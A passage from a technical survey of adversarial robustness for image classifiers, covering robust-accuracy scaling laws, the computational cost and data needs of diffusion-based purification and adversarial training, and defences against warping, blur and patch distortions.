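where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures and $F$ their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and worse synthetic pictures raise it. A straight line fitted to the same networks converts loss to accuracy:

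$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The team's best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, which took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. With an FID of 1.65, the best generator's score, the three terms of the formula are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, and the predicted accuracy is about 74%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually lowers accuracy by about a point more than the attack used to fit the formula.

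Further gains require much more computation. If the network and dataset grow together, which is optimal under the formula, ten times as much computation shrinks the first two terms by only about 24%. For the best network, that would add about 2.4 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely large network and dataset would reach only about 84% accuracy under attack with the best image generator, or about 90% with perfect synthetic images. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect data. That is 700 million times the compute used for their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

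The plateau is extrapolated far beyond the data, since no network in the study exceeded 74% accuracy. A more complex formula, fitted to all seven generators, gives a limit nearer 87% if the same line converts loss to accuracy. Both formulas describe only one type of network and one training method, so a better method could reach higher accuracy with the same computation.

### Pictures that no longer match their labels

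To find out whether the plateau reflected a real limit, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

The estimate that a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels comes from that average. With a stricter count, the team found 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the full test set. They called a picture valid if at least two of the four people got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack led most people to give the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

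The match between the plateau and human accuracy may be partly luck. The attack targeted one network, and an attack on a different network would produce different pictures. Three researchers who know the dataset well are a small and unusual sample. But the invalid pictures show that the last few points on this benchmark are not worth the extra computation, because getting them "right" means giving an answer that people would reject.

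### An earlier and gloomier scaling law

Debenedetti and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with between one and ten attack steps, using over ten thousand GPU-hours, and took the best AutoAttack result at each level of computation. They found that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times as much computation raises accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

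Taken literally, this law means that going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much computation. But the networks used to derive it trained on at most a million synthetic pictures, and the best reached only 60.14%. The team also tried to reproduce a published network with a reported 63.58% and got 59.92%. Bartoldson's team passed 70% largely by using hundreds of times as many different pictures and by matching the size of the network to the amount of data. The earlier law mainly describes what happens when computation grows much faster than the amount of data.

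The later study also reduced the computation needed per query. Its network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and took the same computation to train. At 292 FLOPs per parameter, the smaller network uses about 23 billion FLOPs per picture instead of 78 billion. The scaling law also predicts that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, which is usually worthwhile for a defender who expects many queries.

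### How long purification takes

DiffPure, at its usual noise levels, runs its denoising network 100 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 150 times for an ImageNet image. GDMP runs its network 144 times, in four rounds of 36 steps, and its guidance adds more computation to each step. Taking a majority vote over ten purification runs multiplies the total by ten.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* gives times per picture for several defences on RTX 3090s, high-end consumer GPUs:

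| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 0.00001 s | 0.003 s |
| The same filter, then 15-step super-resolution | 0.07 s | 1.1 s |
| DiffPure | 0.6 s | 13.3 s |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 1.8 s | 32.4 s |
| GDMP | 2.2 s | 62.8 s |
| MimicDiffusion | 2.6 s | 146.1 s |

Räber and colleagues measured a similar time for Lee and Kim's purifier on the same kind of GPU, over an hour for 100 ImageNet pictures. Their ResNet-50 classifier took half a second for the same pictures, so the purifier took over 7,200 times as long. The learned compressor CRDR took 1.5 seconds, or 15 milliseconds per picture. Preprocessing can therefore take longer than classification but still be thousands of times faster than a slow purifier.

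Reported times can differ a lot between papers. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, give about 53 seconds per image for DiffPure and 43 for GDMP. Their DiffPure time is four times the one in the table, where DiffPure is faster than GDMP. These differences probably come from hardware and settings, so small speed advantages mean little unless the same team measured both methods.

Debenedetti and colleagues say that adversarially training a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES takes more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, or about 5.5 million GPU-seconds. At 0.6 seconds per picture, DiffPure uses that much time on about nine million pictures. This comparison is rough because the GPUs differ, and the true number of pictures could be several times higher or lower. A service with a million queries a day would reach that number within weeks, and one with a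 thousand a day would take about 25 years.

### Taking fewer, larger steps

The simplest way to speed up a purifier is to keep the same diffusion model and take larger steps. The DDIM sampler estimates the clean image from the network's noise prediction, then uses that estimate to jump straight to a much lower noise level. Each jump relies on a single prediction instead of many small corrections, so the result can be less accurate.

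In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of times the Divide and Conquer purifier of Pei's team runs its network from the usual 200 to four, at noise levels of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They used both versions to protect an AI agent that reads pictures of web pages, as part of a test protocol called AgenticPure. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, purifying a page once took 45.57 seconds with 200 evaluations and 1.05 seconds with four. These times imply about 0.23 seconds per evaluation and about 0.14 seconds of other work.

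Purification can be slow even with few denoising steps. Lin and colleagues ran SSNI, which adjusts the noise to each input, with only two denoising steps. It took 12.35 seconds per page, probably because it first runs a network many times to estimate how much noise to add.

Super-resolution models, which turn a blurred or small picture into a sharp one, also need fewer steps because they start from a picture instead of noise. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, an averaging filter blurs the picture and a super-resolution model then restores the detail. On ImageNet, purification took 0.4 seconds with four steps, 1.1 with 15 and 4.0 with 50. Reported accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose only from 65.30% to 68.13%.

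Those accuracies are unreliable because the attacks left out the filter's gradient. The paper presents this as a strength of the defence, whose code blocks that gradient. But this is gradient masking, and it is unusually easy to remove because the filter only averages neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can derive its exact gradient and put it back.

### Distilling a purifier into one step

Distillation trains a second network to do in one step what a diffusion model does in many. Most one-step purifiers use a consistency model. A deterministic sampler traces a path from each noisy picture to a clean one, and a consistency model $f$ learns to give the same answer anywhere on that path:

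$$f(x_t, t) = f(x_{t'}, t')$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are points on one path at noise levels $t$ and $t'$. Training works in four steps:

1. Add noise to a training picture.
2. Use the original diffusion model to move a short way along the path, to a slightly less noisy picture.
3. Run the new network on the noisier picture, and a slowly updated copy of it on the less noisy one.
4. Adjust the new network so that its answer moves closer to the copy's.

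At almost zero noise, the network must return its input unchanged, which is correct because the input is already almost clean. Training gradually extends correct outputs to higher noise levels, until the network can convert a very noisy picture directly into a clean one.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) introduced OSCP, a purifier of this kind, and reported a time of 0.1 seconds per purification. Huang and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds for OSCP and 0.2 seconds for their own purifier, DBLP.

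DBLP starts from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on compressed pictures. During distillation, the noisy pictures also contain a share of an adversarial perturbation, and this share shrinks to zero along the diffusion path. DBLP uses the same formula for the share as ADBM, the purifier that Li's team trained on attacked pictures. Distillation takes 20,000 steps of four pictures each and updates only a small set of added weights.

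A single step tends to lose fine detail, so DBLP also gives the network a map of the picture's edges. To make the map, DBLP blurs the picture by several amounts, finds the edges in each version and combines them. The map raised robust accuracy only from 74.2% to 75.6% but made the output look considerably more like the original. DBLP computes the map from the attacked picture, so an attacker can try to alter the edges too.

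### What the fast purifiers lose under attack

The robust accuracies reported for distilled purifiers are hard to believe, because they put one step of denoising in front of a ResNet-50 far ahead of both slower purification and adversarial training. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* reports 74.19% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues report 74.8% for DBLP under AutoAttack at 4/255, only 3.2 points below its clean accuracy. The much slower DiffPure kept about 35% under Liu's long attack, and the strongest adversarially trained network that Reznik's team tested kept 62.3%.

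DBLP's own results give reason for doubt. At 8/255, it kept 74.2% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD but 63.0% under ten steps of Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to shape its perturbations. A ten-step attack should not beat a 200-step one if the longer attack is working well. The ImageNet comparison gives results under PGD with EOT for two other purifiers but not for DBLP, so its robustness against a proper adaptive attack is still unknown.

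Fast purifiers would probably do worse under such an attack, for two reasons. Each gradient takes far less computation, so an attacker can use exact gradients, many attack steps and many random draws. Fast purifiers also run fewer purification steps, which usually means less fresh noise, and part of DiffPure's measured robustness depended on that noise.

Lin and colleagues attacked their four-step purifier with exact gradients, and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. They did not run the same attack on the 200-step version, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from taking fewer steps.

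### Purifying a million pages a day

Suppose a company runs agents that read a million web pages a day and purifies each page four times, combining the results into one decision. With the 200-step purifier, this takes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 4 \times 45.57\ \text{s}}{86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 2{,}110\ \text{GPUs}$$

running all day. The four-step version needs 49. If an H100 costs \$2 an hour to rent, the bill is about \$101,000 a day for the slow version and \$2,350 for the fast one, or 10 cents and a quarter of a cent per page.

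The number of draws matters as much as the time each one takes. The table uses the number that Lin and colleagues chose for each purifier on web-shop pages. DiffCAP, a purifier for models that take both images and text as input, adds noise until there is enough to satisfy its stopping rule.

| Purifier | Seconds per draw | Draws per page | GPUs for a million pages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 200 evaluations | 45.57 | 4 | 2,110 |
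| SSNI | 12.35 | 10 | 1,430 |
| DiffCAP | 0.57 | 8 | 53 |
| Divide and Conquer, four evaluations | 1.05 | 4 | 49 |

The four-step purifier took 1.41 seconds per draw on photographs containing text, and it needed a vote over 20 draws to keep the loss of performance on clean inputs low. Purifying a million photographs with text a day would take 327 GPUs, nearly seven times as many as for the web pages.

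These minimum figures assume that each draw used one GPU, which Lin and colleagues do not specify, and that pages arrive evenly through the day. More GPUs only partly solve the separate problem of delay. Four GPUs can purify a page four times in parallel, but the agent still has to wait 46 seconds for the slow purifier before it can read the page. Reading 20 pages in sequence would add about 15 minutes to a task.

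### The cost of testing a purifier

An attack on a purifier takes far more computation than the purifier itself. As *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes it, an adaptive attack with $s$ steps runs $k$ independent purifications at every step to estimate the gradient. If one purification takes $n$ network evaluations, the attack on a single picture takes about

$$3 \times s \times k \times n$$

evaluations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, the backward pass and a second forward pass to recalculate intermediate results. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step, this comes to $3 \times 200 \times 20 \times 100$, or 1.2 million evaluations. Attacking an adversarially trained classifier with 100 steps of PGD takes the equivalent of 200 forward passes.

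Researchers therefore test purifiers on small samples. Liu's attack on 1,024 ImageNet images took a week, and at that speed the full validation set of 50,000 would have taken almost a year. Räber and colleagues left diffusion-based compressors out of their main experiments because testing them at scale required too much computation. Even for much faster compressors, they ran their longest attacks on only 5,000 images.

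If a purifier gets about half the attacked pictures right, sampling error alone gives these 95% margins:

| Pictures tested | Margin in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.7 | Lin and colleagues, adaptive attacks on web pages |
| 256 | ±6.1 | Kassis and colleagues |
| 512 | ±4.3 | Nie and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 |

Many published improvements in purification are only a few percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 512 images unless both methods were tested on the same images. Because testing takes so much computation, researchers are also tempted to use fewer attack steps, fewer random draws or approximate gradients, all of which make a defence look stronger.

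Making the purifier deterministic reduces the computation. *PurSAMERE* fixes the random numbers and gives them to the attacker, so each attack step needs one purification instead of $k$. The tests still rely on BPDA's approximate gradients, but the saved computation allows up to 200 steps.

Some researchers count the computation an attack needs as part of a defence's protection. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* calls PGD with EOT impractical for real-time attacks because it takes so much time and memory. Räber and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that a defence is not robust just because its gradient is hard to compute. An attacker can also prepare an image in advance and use it against every copy of the same system, while the defender has to purify every image that arrives.

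## Auxiliary data: what each defence has to be given

Adversarial training needs the most data, because a network usually needs many more images to learn a task robustly than to learn it without robustness. Purification needs a diffusion model already trained on suitable images. Preprocessing usually needs no extra data.

### Why robust learning takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that the gap exists even in a very simple setting. Each input has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and $d$ features:

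$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical feature averages about 1 in size, with opposite signs in the two classes. The noise $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner sees $n$ labelled examples, computes the weights

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

and classifies a new input by the sign of $w \cdot x$.

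Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and $\sigma$ is 5. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 58% of the time. With one training example, each weight is the true average plus noise five times as large. The classifier is still almost always right, because the true averages add up across the features while the noise mostly cancels.

As with any linear model, an attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum because it adds their absolute values. The table shows the results for an l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ of 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the two class averages.

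| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 10 | almost 100% | over 99% |

If the noise grows with $d^{1/4}$, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so in this model robust accuracy on such photographs would require seven times as many examples at the same perturbation budget.

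A cleverer learner could not do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every method fails when

$$n \le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where $c$ is a constant. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of the class averages is close to zero in every feature. If no feature of the estimate exceeds $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input. As far as the learner can tell, the two classes then look the same, and its accuracy is no better than chance.

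However, the gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, like a black or white pixel. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change any feature's sign, so rounding removes the perturbation and one example is again enough. A similar thresholding layer reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

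### An exponential gap, and evidence from real pictures

The artificial tasks in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* have a much larger gap between the data that ordinary and robust classifiers need. All but one of the features are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination. The last feature also gives the label, but so faintly that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier gets every label right by using the last feature, but a robust one has to learn the table, which doubles in size with each added feature.

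The construction uses 23 features for a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's. The table has about 4.2 million entries, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, averaged over all possible tables. This is a worst case, since photographs that look alike usually belong to the same class.

CIFAR-10 contains faint but useful signals of this kind. Principal component analysis rewrites each picture as a mixture of 3,072 patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The table shows how well networks classify test pictures using only some of these patterns. The last column gives the share of test pictures for which the network provably resists every change with an l2 norm of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

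| Patterns kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | Robust network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

An ordinary network can classify pictures well using patterns that carry only 2% of the variance. A small perturbation can overwrite these patterns, so a robust network has to use stronger ones, but the strongest 16 generalise poorly to new pictures.

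In training on subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the data added about five points of certified accuracy, while extra computation on the same data helped much less. The robust networks could fit the training images almost perfectly, so they did not lack capacity. The five-point figure does not carry over directly to adversarial training at 8/255, because these networks limit how fast their output can change and the perturbation budget is small.

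### Unlabelled photographs

Collecting more labelled pictures takes a lot of work, but most of the labels are unnecessary. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove that in Schmidt's model, the extra examples that robustness requires don't have to be labelled in advance. Ordinary accuracy needs few examples, so an ordinary classifier trained on a few labelled pictures can label the rest. In the 10,000-feature example above, a classifier trained on one labelled example could label the other nine. The robust self-training that Raghunathan and colleagues later tested is based on this method.

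For CIFAR-10, the extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most of its images belong to none of the ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these". They kept the 50,000 best-scoring images for each real class and left out any that were close to a test image.

Compared with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, adding these 500,000 pictures raised robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 55.4% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same pictures gave no robustness, so the extra data helps only when combined with adversarial training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used the same web collection at about the same time, with comparable results.

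An experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, tested how much robust accuracy is lost when extra training images have machine-made labels instead of true ones. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 images with machine-made labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels for those images raised it to 86.4%.

The relevance of the extra examples matters more than whether they are labelled. In the simple model, if only half the unlabelled examples are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that increasing the number of extra pictures from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also notes that as more pictures are extracted from the web collection, they become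 less likely to belong to CIFAR-10's classes.

### Generated pictures

The maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, showed that adversarial training could work without this dataset. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, used it to generate new images, and labelled those with an ordinary classifier.

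Generated pictures help even when the generator has seen only the original training set. Adversarial training has to make the network's answers stable around many different pictures, and a good generator supplies plausible ones that lie between and beyond the originals. Ordinary data augmentation stays too close to them. When Gowal and colleagues blended pairs of training pictures, 90% of the results had a training picture as their nearest neighbour. Of the pictures generated by DDPM, a diffusion model, 29% were nearest to a training picture, 29% to a test picture, and the rest to another generated picture.

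Generators were compared by adding a million pictures from each to the training set. A lower FID means the generated pictures are closer to real ones.

| Source of the extra pictures | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Bell curve fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, an autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
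| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even the bell curves helped a little, although their samples are coloured blurs. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but helped less, possibly because it partly memorised its training images. FID is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a generator is. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also found that DDPM was the only one of three generators whose images prevented robust overfitting.

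Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Their version generates pictures of a requested class, so each picture comes with a label. The table shows the gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The first four rows use the same architecture, and the last uses a larger network.

| Training data beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
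|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million DDPM pictures | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 100 million DDPM pictures | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million EDM pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million pictures from newer generators | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which ranked first on RobustBench as of April 2026. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy at every step, which fits the view that adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy partly because they are trained on too little data.

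Wang and colleagues also varied the amount and quality of the data separately, using a smaller network. Without generated pictures, its robust accuracy peaked at 54.37% and fell to 45.29% by the end of training. With 100,000 generated pictures, the peak was 58.85%. With 500,000, it was 62.76%, and accuracy no longer declined after the peak. Going from 500,000 to 50 million added less than two points. With 20 million pictures, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from about 64% to 67%.

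EDM generates worse images when it takes fewer denoising steps. With five steps, a million images had an FID of 35.54, and training on them gave 57.78% robust accuracy. With ten steps, the FID was 2.48 and robust accuracy was 62.81%. With 20, they were 1.82 and 63.35%. Using more than 20 steps brought no improvement.

The gains are smaller on ImageNet's larger photographs, where Gowal's team raised robust accuracy only from 44.44% to 45.30%. Generated images may add less because ImageNet already has over a million training images, but the team also trained for far fewer epochs than on CIFAR-10.

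### When "no extra data" hides extra data

Synthetic images can bring in outside data indirectly. TinyImageNet is a smaller dataset made from 200 of ImageNet's classes. When Wang's team trained a generator on TinyImageNet alone, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.30%, and clean accuracy rose from 51.56% to 65.19%. Most of the gain therefore came from ImageNet photographs that the classifier was not directly trained on.

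Filters can have the same effect. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a certified CIFAR-10 network trained with a million generated images that had been filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. The CIFAR-10 record of Wang's network is easier to interpret because the generator that produced its extra training images learned only from CIFAR-10's training set. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reused those images to train certified networks, confirms this.

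### The purifier's own training data

The common claim that purification needs no extra data holds only for a defender who already has a suitable diffusion model. Training one requires no labels or adversarial images, and on CIFAR-10 it can use the same 50,000 images as the classifier. But a defender who downloaded the classifier may not have its training images or similar ones.

Some purifiers need more data. ADBM, for example, also trains on attacked pictures, which Li and colleagues make from the existing training pictures.

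A diffusion model trained on the wrong kind of picture can remove the very details that the classifier needs, because denoising suppresses patterns that vary little in the training pictures. Suppose those pictures follow a bell curve with variance $s^2$ along some pattern. After noise up to level $t^*$, the best possible denoiser keeps, on average, this share of an input's departure from the training average:

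$$\frac{\alpha s^2}{\alpha s^2 + 1 - \alpha}$$

At DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting, $\alpha$ is 0.896. The denoiser keeps 90% of the departure along a pattern with variance 1 and only 8% along one with variance 0.01. Suppose the model was trained on everyday photographs, in which a faint texture hardly varies, and the input is a medical scan in which that texture indicates disease. The purifier would remove most of the texture as noise, with or without an attack.

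Tests of purifiers usually use a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images it purifies. Nie and colleagues, for example, used a diffusion model trained on faces to purify faces. Such results do not show how much a mismatch lowers accuracy, so a defender should measure clean accuracy on their own inputs before relying on a public diffusion model. The TinyImageNet results suggest that a generator trained on a broader collection can be better than one trained on a small matching set, but those generators were used to make training pictures, not to purify inputs.

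### Purifying network traffic

If no suitable diffusion model exists, the defender can train one. Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* for classifiers that separate malicious network traffic from harmless traffic. Each input is a list of measurements instead of an image, so they used fully connected networks for the diffusion models. They trained these on UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, the two traffic datasets they also used for testing.

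The classifier was 86% accurate on unattacked UNSW-NB15 traffic and 2% accurate under a one-step FGSM attack. Adding and then removing 44 of a possible 1,000 steps of noise raised accuracy under attack to 78% but lowered accuracy on unattacked traffic to 80%. With more noise, the two figures converged and then fell together, and after about 600 steps the data were too noisy to classify. Adding the noise more gradually raised the best accuracy under attack to 81%.

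These results show that purification can work on data other than images, but they are weak evidence of robustness. The perturbations targeted the classifier without the purifier, and attacks of this kind also made JPEG compression look effective. Reconstruction error also depended on the size of the diffusion model. On UNSW-NB15, it was 0.362 with 512 units per layer and 0.008 with 2,048, though the larger network was less stable in training.

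Merzouk and colleagues chose the noise level that gave the best accuracy on attacked examples, and found that this level depends on the size of the perturbation. A defender who tunes a purifier this way needs attacked examples as well as clean ones, and has to guess how large a real attacker's perturbations will be. A hospital with an archive of scans could train its own purifier the same way, but would have to establish separately how much diagnostic detail the purifier preserves.

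### The data behind three CIFAR-10 defences

JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction need no training data. A defender may want some clean and attacked images to choose the filter strength, and defences such as SHIELD retrain the classifier on transformed versions of its existing training set. A few preprocessors need data of their own, including learned compressors and image quilting, which uses a library of a million patches.

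The table counts the pictures behind one defence of each kind on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Real pictures for the classifier | Real pictures for the generative model | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 50,000, labelled | none | none |
| Adversarial training, Wang and colleagues | 50,000, labelled | the same 50,000, labelled | 50 million |
| DiffPure | 50,000, labelled | the same 50,000, unlabelled | none |

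All three defences rely on the same 50,000 photographs. Adversarial training and purification also need a diffusion model trained on those photographs. Wang's team used it before deployment to generate 50 million training pictures, and DiffPure runs it on every query. At 20 denoising steps per picture, generating the 50 million pictures takes at least a billion network evaluations, as many as DiffPure needs for ten million queries. Wang's team trained its network on each photograph about 400 times and on each generated picture between one and two times on average.

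## Complex distortions: warping, blur, colour, patches and smooth changes

Most tests of these defences let the attacker change each pixel value only slightly. A real attacker could instead stick a printed patch on a road sign, or use an optical film to blur or warp the camera's image. These distortions can change pixel values by much more than 8/255 and still leave the object easy to recognise.

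### Five kinds of distortion

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, describe an attack as a search over the settings $v$ of a transformation $T$:

$$\max_{v \in \Omega} L\big(f(T(x, v)),\, y\big)$$

The set $\Omega$ contains the settings that should leave the correct answer unchanged. An ordinary perturbation is the case $T(x,v) = x + v$. Other transformations work differently:

- **Blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, $T(x,k) = x * k$, and the attacker chooses the weights $k$.
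- **A patch** covers part of the picture, $T = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot p$, where $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the pattern on it.
- **Warping** moves pixels. The new value at position $i$ comes from position $i + v_i$ in the original, and if that falls between pixels, it is an average of the four nearest.
- **A colour change** applies the same function to every pixel's colour, for example to make the whole picture slightly warmer.
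- **A smooth or low-frequency change** varies slowly across the picture, so neighbouring pixels change together.

Warping shows why pixel budgets are a poor way to limit these distortions. If the picture shifts by a small amount $v_i$ at a pixel where the local slope in brightness is $\nabla x_i$, the pixel's value changes by roughly $v_i \cdot \nabla x_i$. At an edge where neighbouring pixels differ by 160 brightness steps, a shift of 0.3 pixels changes the value by 48 steps, six times the usual budget. The same shift in a clear sky changes almost nothing.

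Fixed filters mostly remove fine detail and small differences. JPEG generally rounds smooth patterns least, so gradual shading survives compression. Fixed filters also cannot move a warped edge back into place or recover what a patch covers, and compressing a blurred picture only removes more detail.

Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable against the perturbations it trained on, but warping an edge can change pixels by far more than the 8/255 limit. Purification relies on noise strong enough to hide the perturbation and a denoiser that removes what looks unnatural. A patch can be too strong for the noise to hide, and a tint or slight blur can look natural enough for the denoiser to leave in place.

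### Training on one attack and testing on another

In 2022, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, taking the trained networks' figures from earlier papers. They used three attacks: an l-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, an l2 attack with a budget of 1 (twice the usual size), and StAdv, which warps the image by searching for a smooth field of pixel shifts.

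| Defence | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on l-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained on l2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained on warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Each network trained on a single attack still classifies about half of its images correctly under that attack. Robustness carries over partly between the two norms but hardly at all from either norm to warping. Training on warping gives almost no protection against pixel noise, probably because warps barely change flat regions, so the network never learns to ignore noise there.

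DiffPure's row is now mainly of historical interest. Nie's team measured it with the same adjoint gradients that inflated DiffPure's other early scores, so the warping figure is probably too high. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv with exact gradients can defeat purifiers even under majority vote. The damage is hard to see on CIFAR-10 because the images are small and blurry. It is obvious on ImageNet, where the attack stopped working when they adjusted it to preserve image quality.

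Defending against warping also requires more noise. In Nie's tests, DiffPure did best against StAdv at a noise level of 0.15, compared with 0.1 or less against attacks bounded by the two norms. The table uses 0.125 as a compromise.

### Training on several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of attack. The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set:

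$$\text{union accuracy} = \Pr\big[\text{correct under attack } 1, \ldots, \text{and attack } K\big]$$

Union accuracy, the share of pictures on which a network withstands every attack tested, cannot exceed its accuracy under the most damaging single attack and can be much lower. If a network withstands one attack on 60% of pictures and a second attack also on 60%, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how far the two groups of pictures overlap. *S2O* (2026) reports record union accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks (the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), but these attacks do not include warping, blur or patches.

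Training on a broader set of attacks takes more computation, and the attacks can interfere with one another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21 attacks, including fog, snow, blur, JPEG artefacts and elastic warping. If each attack took ten steps, training on all 21 with Mądry's loss would take the equivalent of 483 forward passes per picture, compared with 23 for one attack.

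The team measured the interference by fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network that resisted l-infinity attacks on one attack after another, for three epochs each. The changes in accuracy summed to −0.355 over all pairs of training and test attacks, so the network lost more robustness than it gained. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most other distortions, but training on most other distortions weakened robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

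The team's own method trains on one attack at a time, switching between them. It favours attacks where recent training has reduced the model's loss on that attack without raising its loss on others, and it regularly returns to attacks it has not used for a while. This avoids most of the extra computation, and the team reports better overall robustness than with random selection. The defender still has to list the attacks in advance.

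### Training against a perceptual limit

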